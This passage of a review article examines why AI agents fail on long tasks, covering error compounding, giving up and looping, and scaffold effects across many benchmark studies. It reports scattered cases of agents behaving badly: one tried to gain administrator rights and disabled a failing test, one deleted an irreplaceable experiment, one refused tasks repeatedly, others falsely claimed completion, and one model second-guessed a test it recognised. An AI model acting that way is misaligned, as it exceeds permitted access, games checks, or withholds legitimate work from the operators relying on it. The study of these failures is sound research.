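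The thinking models may also have avoided the effect in a way that does not carry over to harder work. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. Ignoring past errors helps a model avoid copying them, but an agent in the middle of a long project has to find and undo them.

To get evidence from more realistic tasks, the researchers reviewed failed runs that others had already annotated and looked for agents that repeated a mistake until the run degenerated. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, resembled self-conditioning. The figure was 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They acknowledge that judging steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't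 find a better approach, so these percentages are best read as upper estimates.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Running a small business is closer to the work people want agents to do. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of the company Andon Labs, simulates one to measure long-term coherence. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested that this was what AI agents lacked.

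The agent begins with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It emails wholesalers, tells a second agent to stock the machine, sets prices and waits for customers, and none of these tasks is hard. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and most runs use around 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

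Every model failed in some runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, finished with $844.

The breakdowns usually began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods were already in the storeroom. The goods sometimes arrived later in the day, so the agent's attempt to stock the machine failed. A person would probably have waited or looked again. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When it found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI model, began with the same mistake. Later the model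 began writing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and it continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

Someone who discounts such failures would add a sentence about delivery times to the prompt. That would probably have saved many of these runs, but it would correct only this misunderstanding. The second view concerns what the agents did next, which turned a recoverable error into the loss of the whole business. The scaffold already had a general remedy for giving up. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission. Sonnet answered that the business was dead and that no mission could continue. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover, but only after more than 800 messages, when it noticed the date on an email it had seen before.

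Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the models broke down because their context had filled up. Across nine models, they found almost no relation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the context reached its 30,000-token limit (a correlation of 0.167). Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full. This is evidence against the idea that growing inputs confused the models. It is weaker evidence against forgetting, because an agent starts to lose old information only when its context is full, and the loss may cause failures weeks later.

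Current models run the business much better. Andon Labs has replaced the test with a harder version that covers a full year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. That month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than its predecessor. Dollar totals from the two versions are not comparable, but averages this high are unlikely if many runs collapse in the first few weeks, as Sonnet's did.

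Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Astra earned about a quarter of that. The gap is hard to interpret because profit depends on bargaining and pricing as well as coherence.

Claude Fable 5.2's low score in a test of running a vending machine for a year looks more like a result of misplaced suspicion than of lost coherence. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model came twelfth. It recognised the test and recalled details of the published paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices.

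### Long tasks and long runs

A run can be long because the task is long or because the agent keeps failing at something short. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases with the example of an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it is stuck on one part. They therefore measure a task by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many actions a particular agent takes.

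Wang and colleagues lengthened tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip and by joining several tasks into one. GPT-5 variants and Claude models attempted the tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, in more than 3,100 runs. They report that as the tasks grew, planning failures and memory failures, such as losing sight of a constraint in the instructions, became dominant. They infer that larger models alone will not be enough.

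The second view predicts this pattern, since a model that only made careless slips at a constant rate would fail more often on longer tasks but in much the same ways. The labels are somewhat uncertain, however. A language model assigned them, and the researchers checked its labels against experts' labels on 40 runs. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.84 between the model and the human labels but only 0.61 between the human annotators, so they often disagreed about why a run had failed.

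Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent that forgets constraints needs a mechanism to track them explicitly, which could be a file and a rule in the scaffold. So even researchers who diagnose a deep weakness in planning and memory may recommend what proponents of the first view would call modest engineering.

### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how errors spread. They collected 2,518 transcripts: 1,851 of terminal use, 565 of software engineering and 102 of data analysis in biology. The terminal and software engineering transcripts came from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the biology transcripts came from eight.

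Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as an error if it committed the agent to something (merely reading a file did not), was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led the task away from any path that could still solve it. Rahman and colleagues allowed for later steps that offset an error, although the last condition, taken literally, would rule out recovery. Because of this condition, their figures describe serious mistakes and may leave out slips that an agent corrected at once.

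Two annotators labelled each run independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step the mistake occurred in. For the programming and terminal runs, the team checked and standardised step labels from existing datasets. Language models then classified the mistakes and judged whether the agent had noticed them.

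Agents made at least one mistake in about 1,125 runs. In 69.5 per cent of these runs, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5 per cent, it never acknowledged the first mistake in its reasoning, and in 72.6 per cent, it carried on by taking new actions or declaring the work done. When an agent did notice the mistake, an error message had usually alerted it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

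Rahman and colleagues call these three behaviours together the "failure signature", but they do not form a single syndrome. Each is common, yet all three occurred together in just 13.7 per cent of the runs with a mistake, less than the 19 per cent or so expected from their separate rates if they were unrelated.

The step labels also give a measure of how mistakes spread, with no language model as judge.

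| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs with no decisive mistake | 50% | 43% |
| Failed runs that end on a step labelled correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

After a wrong step, the next one was roughly eleven to fourteen times more likely to be wrong. This resembles self-conditioning, but it could have other causes. Errors will cluster in harder tasks, and an agent may also take several wrong steps in a row because it chose a hopeless approach. Sinha and colleagues could rule out such explanations because they planted the errors themselves, but only in a toy task. Together the two studies are fair evidence that errors lead to more errors in real work, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the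 model reading its own mistakes.

In the same classification, invalid commands, repeated actions and other execution faults made up 45 per cent of all mistakes but only 24 per cent of first mistakes. Most of them followed from an earlier fault, while reasoning and planning errors started 46 per cent of failed runs. If loops usually begin this way, a repetition detector leaves the original error uncorrected. This would also explain why three of METR's patched GPT-4o runs ended in loops once METR had blocked the unsupported conclusions. The two language models that classified the mistakes agreed only moderately on which faults were original and which were consequences (a kappa of 0.64), so the exact shares are uncertain.

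In one paper, 84.1 per cent of failed programming and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct (a caption in the same paper gives 83.5 per cent). About half of these runs had no decisive mistake, so every step, including the last, was labelled "correct". The figure is still a good reason not to judge a run by its final screen, but it doesn't measure how often agents falsely claim success.

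### How general the pattern is

Rahman and colleagues found the signature under all four scaffolds they examined for programming and terminal work. They conclude that it is a property of long-horizon agency rather than of any one model or scaffold. That conclusion would strongly support the second view, but their data are not strong enough to establish it.

SWE-agent and OpenHands ran only on software engineering tasks, Terminus 2 ran only on terminal tasks, and mini-SWE-agent ran on both. When agents recover less often under Terminus 2 than under OpenHands, the cause could therefore be the scaffold, the tasks or both. Separating them would require running the same models on the same tasks under each scaffold. The fact that the failures recurred under these four scaffolds also doesn't show what would happen under one built to catch first mistakes.

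The overall recovery rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Terminal runs make up almost three quarters of the collection. Agents solved 72 per cent of the software tasks on which they had made a mistake, so a collection with more programming would have produced a much higher average. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery, self-detection and differences between fields as directional, because they rest on smaller samples.

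In 588 failed runs, about 43 per cent of all failures, the annotators found no single decisive mistake. These failures built up gradually, so they do not fit the account in which an agent makes one early error and fails to catch it. Someone who believes the limits are real may still regard them as the clearest cases of lost coherence. They are also the hardest to repair by patching, because there is no single step to rewind to.

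The difference between programming and terminal work suggests another explanation, that recovery depends on the feedback agents get from their environment. In software engineering, agents failed to notice 76 per cent of first mistakes, yet most of those runs succeeded. Rahman and colleagues credit the environment, in which a failing test or an error trace exposes a fault and a passing test confirms the repair. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable check to guide them. Within each field, noticing made hardly any difference to recovery. Agents in software engineering recovered in 76 per cent of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake, while agents in terminal tasks recovered in 18 per cent of runs if they had noticed and 16 per cent if they had not.

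This counts against the claim that agents fail because they cannot see their own errors. Noticing errors was not enough for agents to recover, and agents that didn't notice them often did well when a test suite identified what was broken. Agents seem to lack the ability to turn a suspected error into a verified repair without an external check. That is still a weakness in long tasks, but it is narrower than a general loss of coherence, and its effects depend on the agent's environment.

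### A verifier that finds the mistakes

The same paper also contains the best argument against its pessimistic conclusions. Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the transcripts into a benchmark called TRAVERSE, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a run. Six leading models did poorly, with top scores of 26.8 per cent on software engineering (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3 per cent on terminal tasks (GPT-5.5). The models often came close, however. GPT-5.5, for example, came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software runs. It also flagged many sound runs as failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the real failures in software engineering.

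The researchers then trained their own verifier, Scout, from a model with 4 billion parameters. It learned from 1,904 labelled runs, first by imitating written analyses that matched the human labels and then by reinforcement learning. Most steps in most runs are correct, so a verifier could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, the researchers scored Scout by multiplying the share of correct steps it approved by the share of wrong steps it caught, so approving every step of a failed run earned zero. On programming and terminal runs it had not been trained on, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models did. Rahman and colleagues report that it could also locate them in the biology runs, although it had not been trained on any from that field.

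Scout also improved results without any change to the agents, by picking from several attempts at the same task the one it rated most likely to be correct. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks with five attempts at each, this raised success from 81.8 per cent for a single attempt to 90.2 per cent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the selector, success was 84.3 per cent. Scout's gains were smaller elsewhere, from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on a software benchmark and from 50.1 to 53.2 per cent on the biology tasks.

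The terminal result is seven or eight more solved tasks. At least one attempt at each had already succeeded, because selection can only pick from what the agents produced. People who discount persistence failures can fairly take this as evidence that the agents had the ability but used it unreliably. But Scout improved the result by discarding runs that mistakes had ruined, not by helping any agent recover from a mistake.

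Whether a remedy like this makes the original deficit less real depends partly on what counts as a remedy. METR calls a failure spurious only if the fix is both easy and general. Scout is cheap to run and carries over to a new field, which suggests that it qualifies. But it needed human judgements on almost two thousand runs, and its effect outside terminal tasks was modest. METR's further condition for failures of disposition, that a trained model can identify them with high accuracy, is also in doubt, because doing better than judges that find fewer than a third of the mistakes does not establish high accuracy.

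A more basic objection is that Scout may do part of the problem-solving itself. Discounting a failure is supposed to be legitimate when the remedy leaves that work to the agent. But if recognising a bad run is part of solving the problem, Scout's success confirms that the agent needed help with that part.

The objection is right about the agent on its own but proves less about what people can build with it. Human programmers also depend on compilers and tests to find their errors, and we still say they can program. If whoever runs the agent has a verifier, the combined system has the ability, and an evaluation of that system should give credit for it, though an evaluation of the unaided agent should not. The agent has the same deficit either way, but the deficit limits the results only when the agent works without a verifier.

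Selection also requires that someone can run the task several times and discard the failures, which is easy on a benchmark but often impossible elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. To prevent such a loss, a verifier would have to stop the agent before the deletion. Rahman and colleagues propose this use, but they tested Scout only on choosing among finished runs.

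## Whether agents judge badly when to stop or only lean the wrong way

Without a verifier to stop it, an agent has to decide at every step whether to continue, change course or stop. Looping and giving up are opposite errors in that decision, since one means continuing too long and the other stopping too soon.

An agent may be able to tell a promising situation from a hopeless one and still tend to stop too early or too late. An instruction can correct this tendency. But an agent may also be unable to tell the two situations apart. Telling that agent to persist will make it persist in both, so it will give up less often but loop more.

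### Two errors and one threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two possibilities. Engineers developed it for radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. The example below applies it to agents, using invented numbers.

Suppose a stuck agent reduces everything it has seen so far to a single score for how promising its situation looks. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 in recoverable situations and 0 in hopeless ones, so the two distributions overlap a good deal. The agent continues if the score is above a threshold and stops if it is below.

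With the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the means, the agent abandons 31 per cent of recoverable situations and continues in 31 per cent of hopeless ones. Suppose an engineer adds "do not give up" to the prompt, which lowers the threshold to −0.5. The agent then abandons only 7 per cent of recoverable situations, but it continues in 69 per cent of hopeless ones. The instruction changes how the agent acts on its evidence without improving that evidence. Reducing both errors requires moving the two distributions further apart. If their means are 2 and 0, a threshold of 1 reduces both errors to 16 per cent.

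| Invented example | Means | Threshold | Recoverable situations abandoned | Hopeless situations continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Told not to give up | 1 and 0 | −0.5 | 7% | 69% |
| Better judgement | 2 and 0 | 1 | 16% | 16% |

People who discount persistence failures are picturing a different agent, one that judges well but has a badly placed threshold. Its signal might average 4 in recoverable situations and 0 in hopeless ones. With a threshold of 4, it would abandon half of all recoverable situations and almost never continue in a hopeless one. Lowering the threshold to 2 would cut the first error to about 2 per cent and raise the second only to about the same level. An instruction to persist longer would then fix most of the early quitting and add few futile attempts, which is the reasoning behind METR's requirement that a spurious failure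 err mostly in one direction.

Whether lowering the threshold helps also depends on how many situations are recoverable. For the original agent, lowering it to −0.5 cuts the overall error rate from 31 to 13 per cent if nine in ten situations are recoverable, but raises it to 38 per cent if only half are. An instruction to persist can therefore raise an agent's score on a benchmark of solvable tasks without improving its judgement.

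A model can have one of these weaknesses without the other. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players fill nets and may abandon one net for another. GPT-5 stuck with its choice for longer than people did and filled fewer nets on average, but when it switched, it picked the best option as efficiently as people did. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but still filled fewer nets, possibly because it made worse choices after switching. Advice to switch sooner might help GPT-5, but there is little reason to expect it to help Qwen3.

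### From GPT-4 to o1

If a new model differs from an old one only in its threshold for stopping, it should make fewer errors of one kind, stopping too early or too late, and more of the other. An old comparison by METR seems to show this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sampled 31 failed runs by an agent using a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1, and classified each by its main reason for failure.

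| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39 per cent of failures in older models to 6 per cent in newer ones, while abandonment rose from 26 to 50 per cent. Their combined total barely changed, from 20 of 31 failures to 18 of 32. Kwa and colleagues treat the fall in repetition as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes, but a model that quits sooner will also repeat itself less.

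However, these are shares of failures, so when loops disappear from a sample, the shares of the other categories grow. If loops are left out of both samples, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42 per cent) and 16 of o1's 30 (53 per cent), a much smaller rise. A model that fails half as often can also double abandonment's share of its failures without abandoning any more tasks. Finding out whether o1 gave up more often requires a count over all attempts, including the successful ones.

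The two sets of failures also came from different tasks. Because o1 solved more tasks, the ones it failed were harder. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this, or some peculiarity of o1, may explain the rise in abandonment. o1 also ran in a slightly different scaffold. Their abandonment category includes agents that submitted a solution without checking it, so it combines giving up with false completion claims. The table is good evidence that o1 looped less than GPT-4, but it doesn't show whether o1 judged better when to stop.

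### Running out of time

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger count for newer models. It tested 17 models on 46 tasks each, with a 90-minute limit per task. The tasks included repairing a climate-data program, reproducing a published experiment and playing Super Mario through a terminal. All but one of the models ran in the same scaffold, Terminus-2.

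After each run, a program checked the subtasks and combined their scores into a reward between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues counted a task as solved if the reward was 0.95 or above. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that level, and 241 scored below 0.05. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 13 of the 46 tasks.

The researchers then broke down 660 unresolved runs by how they ended. In 518 of them (79 per cent), the agent was still working when its time ran out. In 124 (19 per cent), the agent stopped by itself, and the rest ended in errors in the surrounding software. The breakdown omits 72 unresolved runs, since only 50 of the 782 runs passed, leaving 732 unresolved. Timeouts were the most common ending however the missing runs ended, but their true share could be anywhere from 71 to 81 per cent, and that of early stops from 17 to 27 per cent.

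Li and colleagues conclude that agents can often string together steps that are each correct but cannot turn them into finished work in time. The runs that timed out were mostly far from finished, with average rewards of between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. A lack of long-horizon coherence could explain this, but slowness would explain it equally well, because a time limit also penalises a model that generates text slowly or waits for long computations. The count of timeouts does not distinguish agents that were looping from those that were repeatedly checking their work or making steady progress. The time limit may also have differed between models, since one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per task.

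The early stops are closer to giving up. Fourteen of the 124 came at a reward of 0.75 or more, including one where Kimi K2.7 Code stopped work on a database task at 0.92. Li and colleagues call these 14 "false finishes" and infer that agents overestimate how complete their work is and check it too little.

The agents could not see the tests that decided most of the reward, though. The checks they could run covered only file formats, command-line behaviour and a few simple examples. An agent that passed all of those had some reason to think it was done, and a more careful one would have had to write harder tests itself. Seven models also stopped, at rewards between 0.80 and 0.87, on the same task, in which the agent acts as a lawyer and answers questions in 70 stages. An agent that has answered every stage and got some wrong may have no sign that anything is left to do. Because so many of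 the fourteen cases come from this one task, it is hard to treat them as evidence of a general habit.

The average reward when agents stopped was 0.11 for Kimi K2.6, 0.51 for its successor, K2.7 Code, and between 0.22 and 0.39 for most other models. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to stopping judgement, saying K2.6 abandoned tasks while most of the work remained. That may be part of the explanation, but an agent can also earn a low reward by working for a long time and doing the work badly. K2.7 Code was better at the tasks in general, solving three while K2.6 solved none.

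The benchmark also tests only whether agents stop too early. Every task has a reference solution that earns full marks, and an agent loses nothing by continuing until time runs out. An agent that never stopped voluntarily would therefore avoid every error the benchmark can detect, even if its judgement was poor.

### Carrying on after the task is solved

Coding agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved an agent's code after every step and later ran the official tests on each version, without showing the agent the results. They could then find the step at which the code first became correct and count how many more the agent took.

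In successful runs by the two main models studied, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the median share of steps taken after the first correct version was 35 to 60 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern. The agents used most of the extra steps to test and reread the code. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and ended with a wrong one.

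Not all of this work is wasted, because an agent that can't see the official tests needs some other way to check its code. The figures also let us estimate the effect of telling an agent to stop sooner, taking the extreme case where it always submits its first edit. For Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, the first edit was correct in 82 per cent of the runs that ever reached a correct version. By continuing to work, the agent finished 99 per cent of those runs successfully. For Seed-OSS, a third open model, on a harder benchmark, the figures are 38 and 96 per cent. Always submitting the first edit would therefore save a lot of computing but lose many solutions. To avoid losing them, the agent would have to know which of its edits were right, and changing its threshold for stopping wouldn't give it that knowledge.

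### When the context seems to be running out

Some models stop early because they treat their context as nearly full. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour near its token limit and called this "context anxiety". The term refers here only to what the models write and do.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied giving up with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so the longest puzzles, with 12 disks, took at least 4,095. All the answers fitted within the models' limits. A panel of language models read the reasoning and identified the failures in which the model had abandoned the puzzle on the grounds that it was too long.

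The share of such failures varied widely by model. It was 73 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 42 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, 20 per cent for o4 Mini and 5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that inspired the name, it was 11 per cent. After controlling for model and puzzle size, accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed this concern in its reasoning.

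Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor estimates of length. Models overestimated the number of tokens in their answers by about 24 per cent when they had expressed the concern, and underestimated it by 19 per cent when they had not. This would be a simple lean, a consistent error that more accurate information could correct. But the researchers asked for the estimates after the models had finished, so a high estimate may be more a justification for stopping than the cause of it.

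Their training experiment is more informative. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such concern. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing. After training, the judges detected the concern 12 per cent of the time with five disks, down from 28 per cent, and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 per cent. With seven disks, detection fell from 63 to 34 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 3 to 7 per cent, which is one more puzzle out of thirty.

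So the training removed much of the giving up, as the case for discounting predicts, but the model could rarely solve the larger puzzles it had been abandoning. It now produced long, wrong attempts at them, of up to 38,000 tokens. An evaluator who had counted those abandoned puzzles as successes, on the assumption that the failures were spurious, would have been badly mistaken. The results transferred somewhat better to a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, where accuracy on the easiest grids rose from 3 to 30 per cent. A control model trained on all correct solutions, including those that expressed the concern, reached 23 per cent on those grids, so most of the gain did not depend on removing the concern.

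Instructions about the budget can also change behaviour a lot. Some agents can now compact their own context, replacing older material with a summary to free up space. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) compares models with and without an instruction to consider compacting only when 85 per cent of the budget was in use. Without the instruction, Kimi's median first compaction moved from about 84 per cent of the budget to 29 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 83 to 40 per cent. Claude Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at a median of 16 per cent without it. GPT's behaviour changed less.

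Because one sentence can shift this habit so far, it is a bias that can be corrected. However, compacting early is different from giving up, and it may not be an error. With a small budget, Kimi K3 processed 41 per cent fewer tokens when it managed its own context, and many models have been trained in ways that favour short contexts. Compacting early becomes a problem if the summary omits something the agent needs later.

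### Experiments that count both errors

To separate a lean towards stopping or continuing from poor judgement, researchers need a test that includes both situations where the agent should continue and ones where it should stop. Much of the recent work on persistence meets only part of this requirement. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the scaffold tells agents to finish the task and sends them back to work up to six times, but the benchmark measures how often they break rules. *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores both acting and holding back on paired tasks, but its agents should hold back because the action would be wrong, harmful or unjustified, not because they have stopped making progress.

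*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment the theory calls for. The study added obstacles to 102 solvable programming repairs. Some obstacles were permanent unless the agent got outside help, such as a source folder it had no permission to change. Others were temporary and cleared if the agent tried again, such as a command that failed once. An agent that always persists wastes its budget on the permanent obstacles, and one that stops at the first error fails on the temporary ones.

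For each permanent obstacle, the researchers listed the observations that would show the agent could not get past it. Across eight models, agents collected this evidence in 98.6 per cent of the runs that needed outside help, usually within about ten steps. Yet in about a third of those runs they continued until they had used all 80 steps. One agent, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, retried a write the system had refused, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test.

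The researchers then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, which implied that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent, but the model handed over a few tasks too early, when it would have recovered.

Moving a threshold when the evidence is weak gives a very different result. In the invented example with means of 1 and 0, a shift big enough to cut needless continuation from 34 to 6.7 per cent would raise abandonment of recoverable situations from about 28 to about 69 per cent. The small loss that Chen and colleagues observed suggests that most of these agents could tell the two kinds of obstacle apart but leaned towards continuing, perhaps because their training rewarded completed tasks. The comparison is loose, since the tool gave agents a new action as well as a new threshold.

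The remedy helped Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal but did almost nothing for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used the tool. For Qwen, the researchers had the scaffold check for the telltale evidence and prompt the agent to review what work remained. On a separate set of tasks, the share that Qwen solved after the researchers restored the environment rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent. Because the scaffold detected that the agent was stuck, this gain is weaker evidence about Qwen's own judgement.

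GPT-6 Astra also leans one way when it reports progress, often calling a complete task unfinished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) had customer service agents for a simulated telephone company label each message with the stage the task had reached, and compared the labels with the actual state of the system. While work was under way, Astra's labels were right at all 726 points checked, once the researchers had removed some formatting that their program could not read, so it never called an unfinished task complete at those points. After the work was complete, only 48 per cent of 135 labels were right, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 erred in the same direction after the work was complete.

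The older GPT-5.5 had a different problem. It identified the current stage correctly at nearly nine in ten points after completion, but at only about one in ten or fewer during the work, when it mostly named a stage it had already passed. Advice to be more or less cautious would not help an agent that loses track of its progress in this way. Even Astra's apparent caution could be a matter of wording, since the models may have understood "completed" to mean that the customer had confirmed the solution.

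In a separate scripted test of nine models, the researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The proportion of points at which models claimed completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent, although the task was no closer to being finished. But a model that is told that another system will do the last step might reasonably conclude that its own part is over, so some of the increase may not reflect bad judgement.

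### Evidence the agent does not have

Chen and colleagues' obstacles produced clear error messages, but ordinary dead ends often do not. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by seven models on terminal tasks. They marked when the agent made the decisive error, when it passed the point after which it never got back on course, and when the first visible sign of trouble appeared. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point of no return, and about 16 for the first visible sign.

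Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable if they saw no recovery, so a better agent might have saved some of these runs. Still, in many runs, nothing the agent could see would have suggested changing course while a change could still have helped. In terms of the example, the scores from promising and hopeless situations overlapped almost completely. An agent can sometimes distinguish the two by running a check that would expose the fault, but it has to think of the check while everything still looks fine.

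Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested what happens when the scaffold requires evidence before an agent can finish. Agents worked on artificial database questions, each from two starting points. In one, the record already supported a complete answer, so the agent should stop, while in the other, the record lacked something the agent could still obtain. Liu compared several rules for deciding when the agent could finish, including a controller modelled on existing software and a language model that read the whole record. A third rule required every claim in the answer to cite a recorded result, and a program had to be able to recompute the claimed value from that result.

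| Rule for stopping | Stopped too early on unfinished tasks | Failed to stop on finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Language model reading the record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 |
| Evidence check | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

Replacing the controller with the language model cut one error by more than half and created the other, much as a stricter threshold would. The evidence check eliminated both, but it relied on someone having specified in advance what a complete answer to each question must contain and how to calculate it, and few long tasks come with such a specification.

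Even with that help, the agents did not always know how to proceed. Under the evidence check, they obtained the missing material in 18 of the 66 unfinished cases, compared with 12 under the controller. Liu's rule prevented every premature stop, but in most of those cases the agent still did not recover, although it could have.

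## Whether the failures follow the model or the scaffold

Liu's evidence check prevented every premature stop without any change to the models, so the scaffold affects how often agents stop early. A failure that is a real limit of a model should persist when the scaffold changes. Researchers can test this with a crossed design, in which they run several models, each in several scaffolds, on the same tasks with the same budgets.

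### Scaffold effects, model effects and interactions

The table gives invented rates of premature stopping for two models in two scaffolds.

| Invented example | Model A, scaffold 1 | Model A, scaffold 2 | Model B, scaffold 1 | Model B, scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold effect | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Model effect | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Interaction | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

If only the scaffold matters, an engineer can remove most of the problem with any model by switching to scaffold 2. If only the model matters, model A stops early equally often in both scaffolds. That would support the view that the failures are real limits, although a third scaffold might still help.

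The model and the scaffold interact when the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Suppose scaffold 2 makes the agent keep a to-do list. Model A uses the list to find unfinished work and stops early less often, while Model B treats a fully ticked list as proof that the task is done and stops early more often. If the rate of early stopping averages 25 per cent for each model across the scaffolds and for each scaffold across the models, a study that reported only those averages would find no difference.

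When the model and scaffold interact, there is also no good answer to which of them is to blame. The failure rate for model A in scaffold 1 is 40 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if the engineer either changes the scaffold or substitutes model B. Since either change removes the same 30 points, those points can't be divided between the two causes. An evaluator can still ask whether any scaffold lowers model A's failure rate, and how hard that scaffold is to build.

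### Nine models in one scaffold

The UK AI Security Institute's review of cybersecurity transcripts covers nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025, but only one scaffold, a simple loop called ReAct. Each model made ten attempts at each task. The Institute labelled the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, where the letter indicates the developer and higher numbers indicate newer models.

The models failed in different ways. A4 went back and forth between approaches, and A1 claimed to have tried them all. B1 repeated the same tool calls and comments, while B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent and needed frequent prompts to continue. B4 repeatedly refused to do the tasks. All nine models had the same tasks, token budget and instructions, including an instruction to be tenacious. The scaffold alone therefore can't explain why one model looped and another gave up.

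To measure resignation, the Institute had a language model check every message in ten failed runs per model for signs such as claiming the task was impossible or asking for more information. These signs appeared in 20 to 60 per cent of the messages from B1, B2 and B3, but almost never in those from the newest models, A4 and B5.

Ten runs is a small sample. A model that resigned in one run in ten would show no resignations in ten runs about 35 per cent of the time. The checks also didn't cover vacillation, which was A4's weakness. A keyword search found a standard refusal in 10 per cent of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31 per cent, so B5's runs had other problems that the small sample mostly missed.

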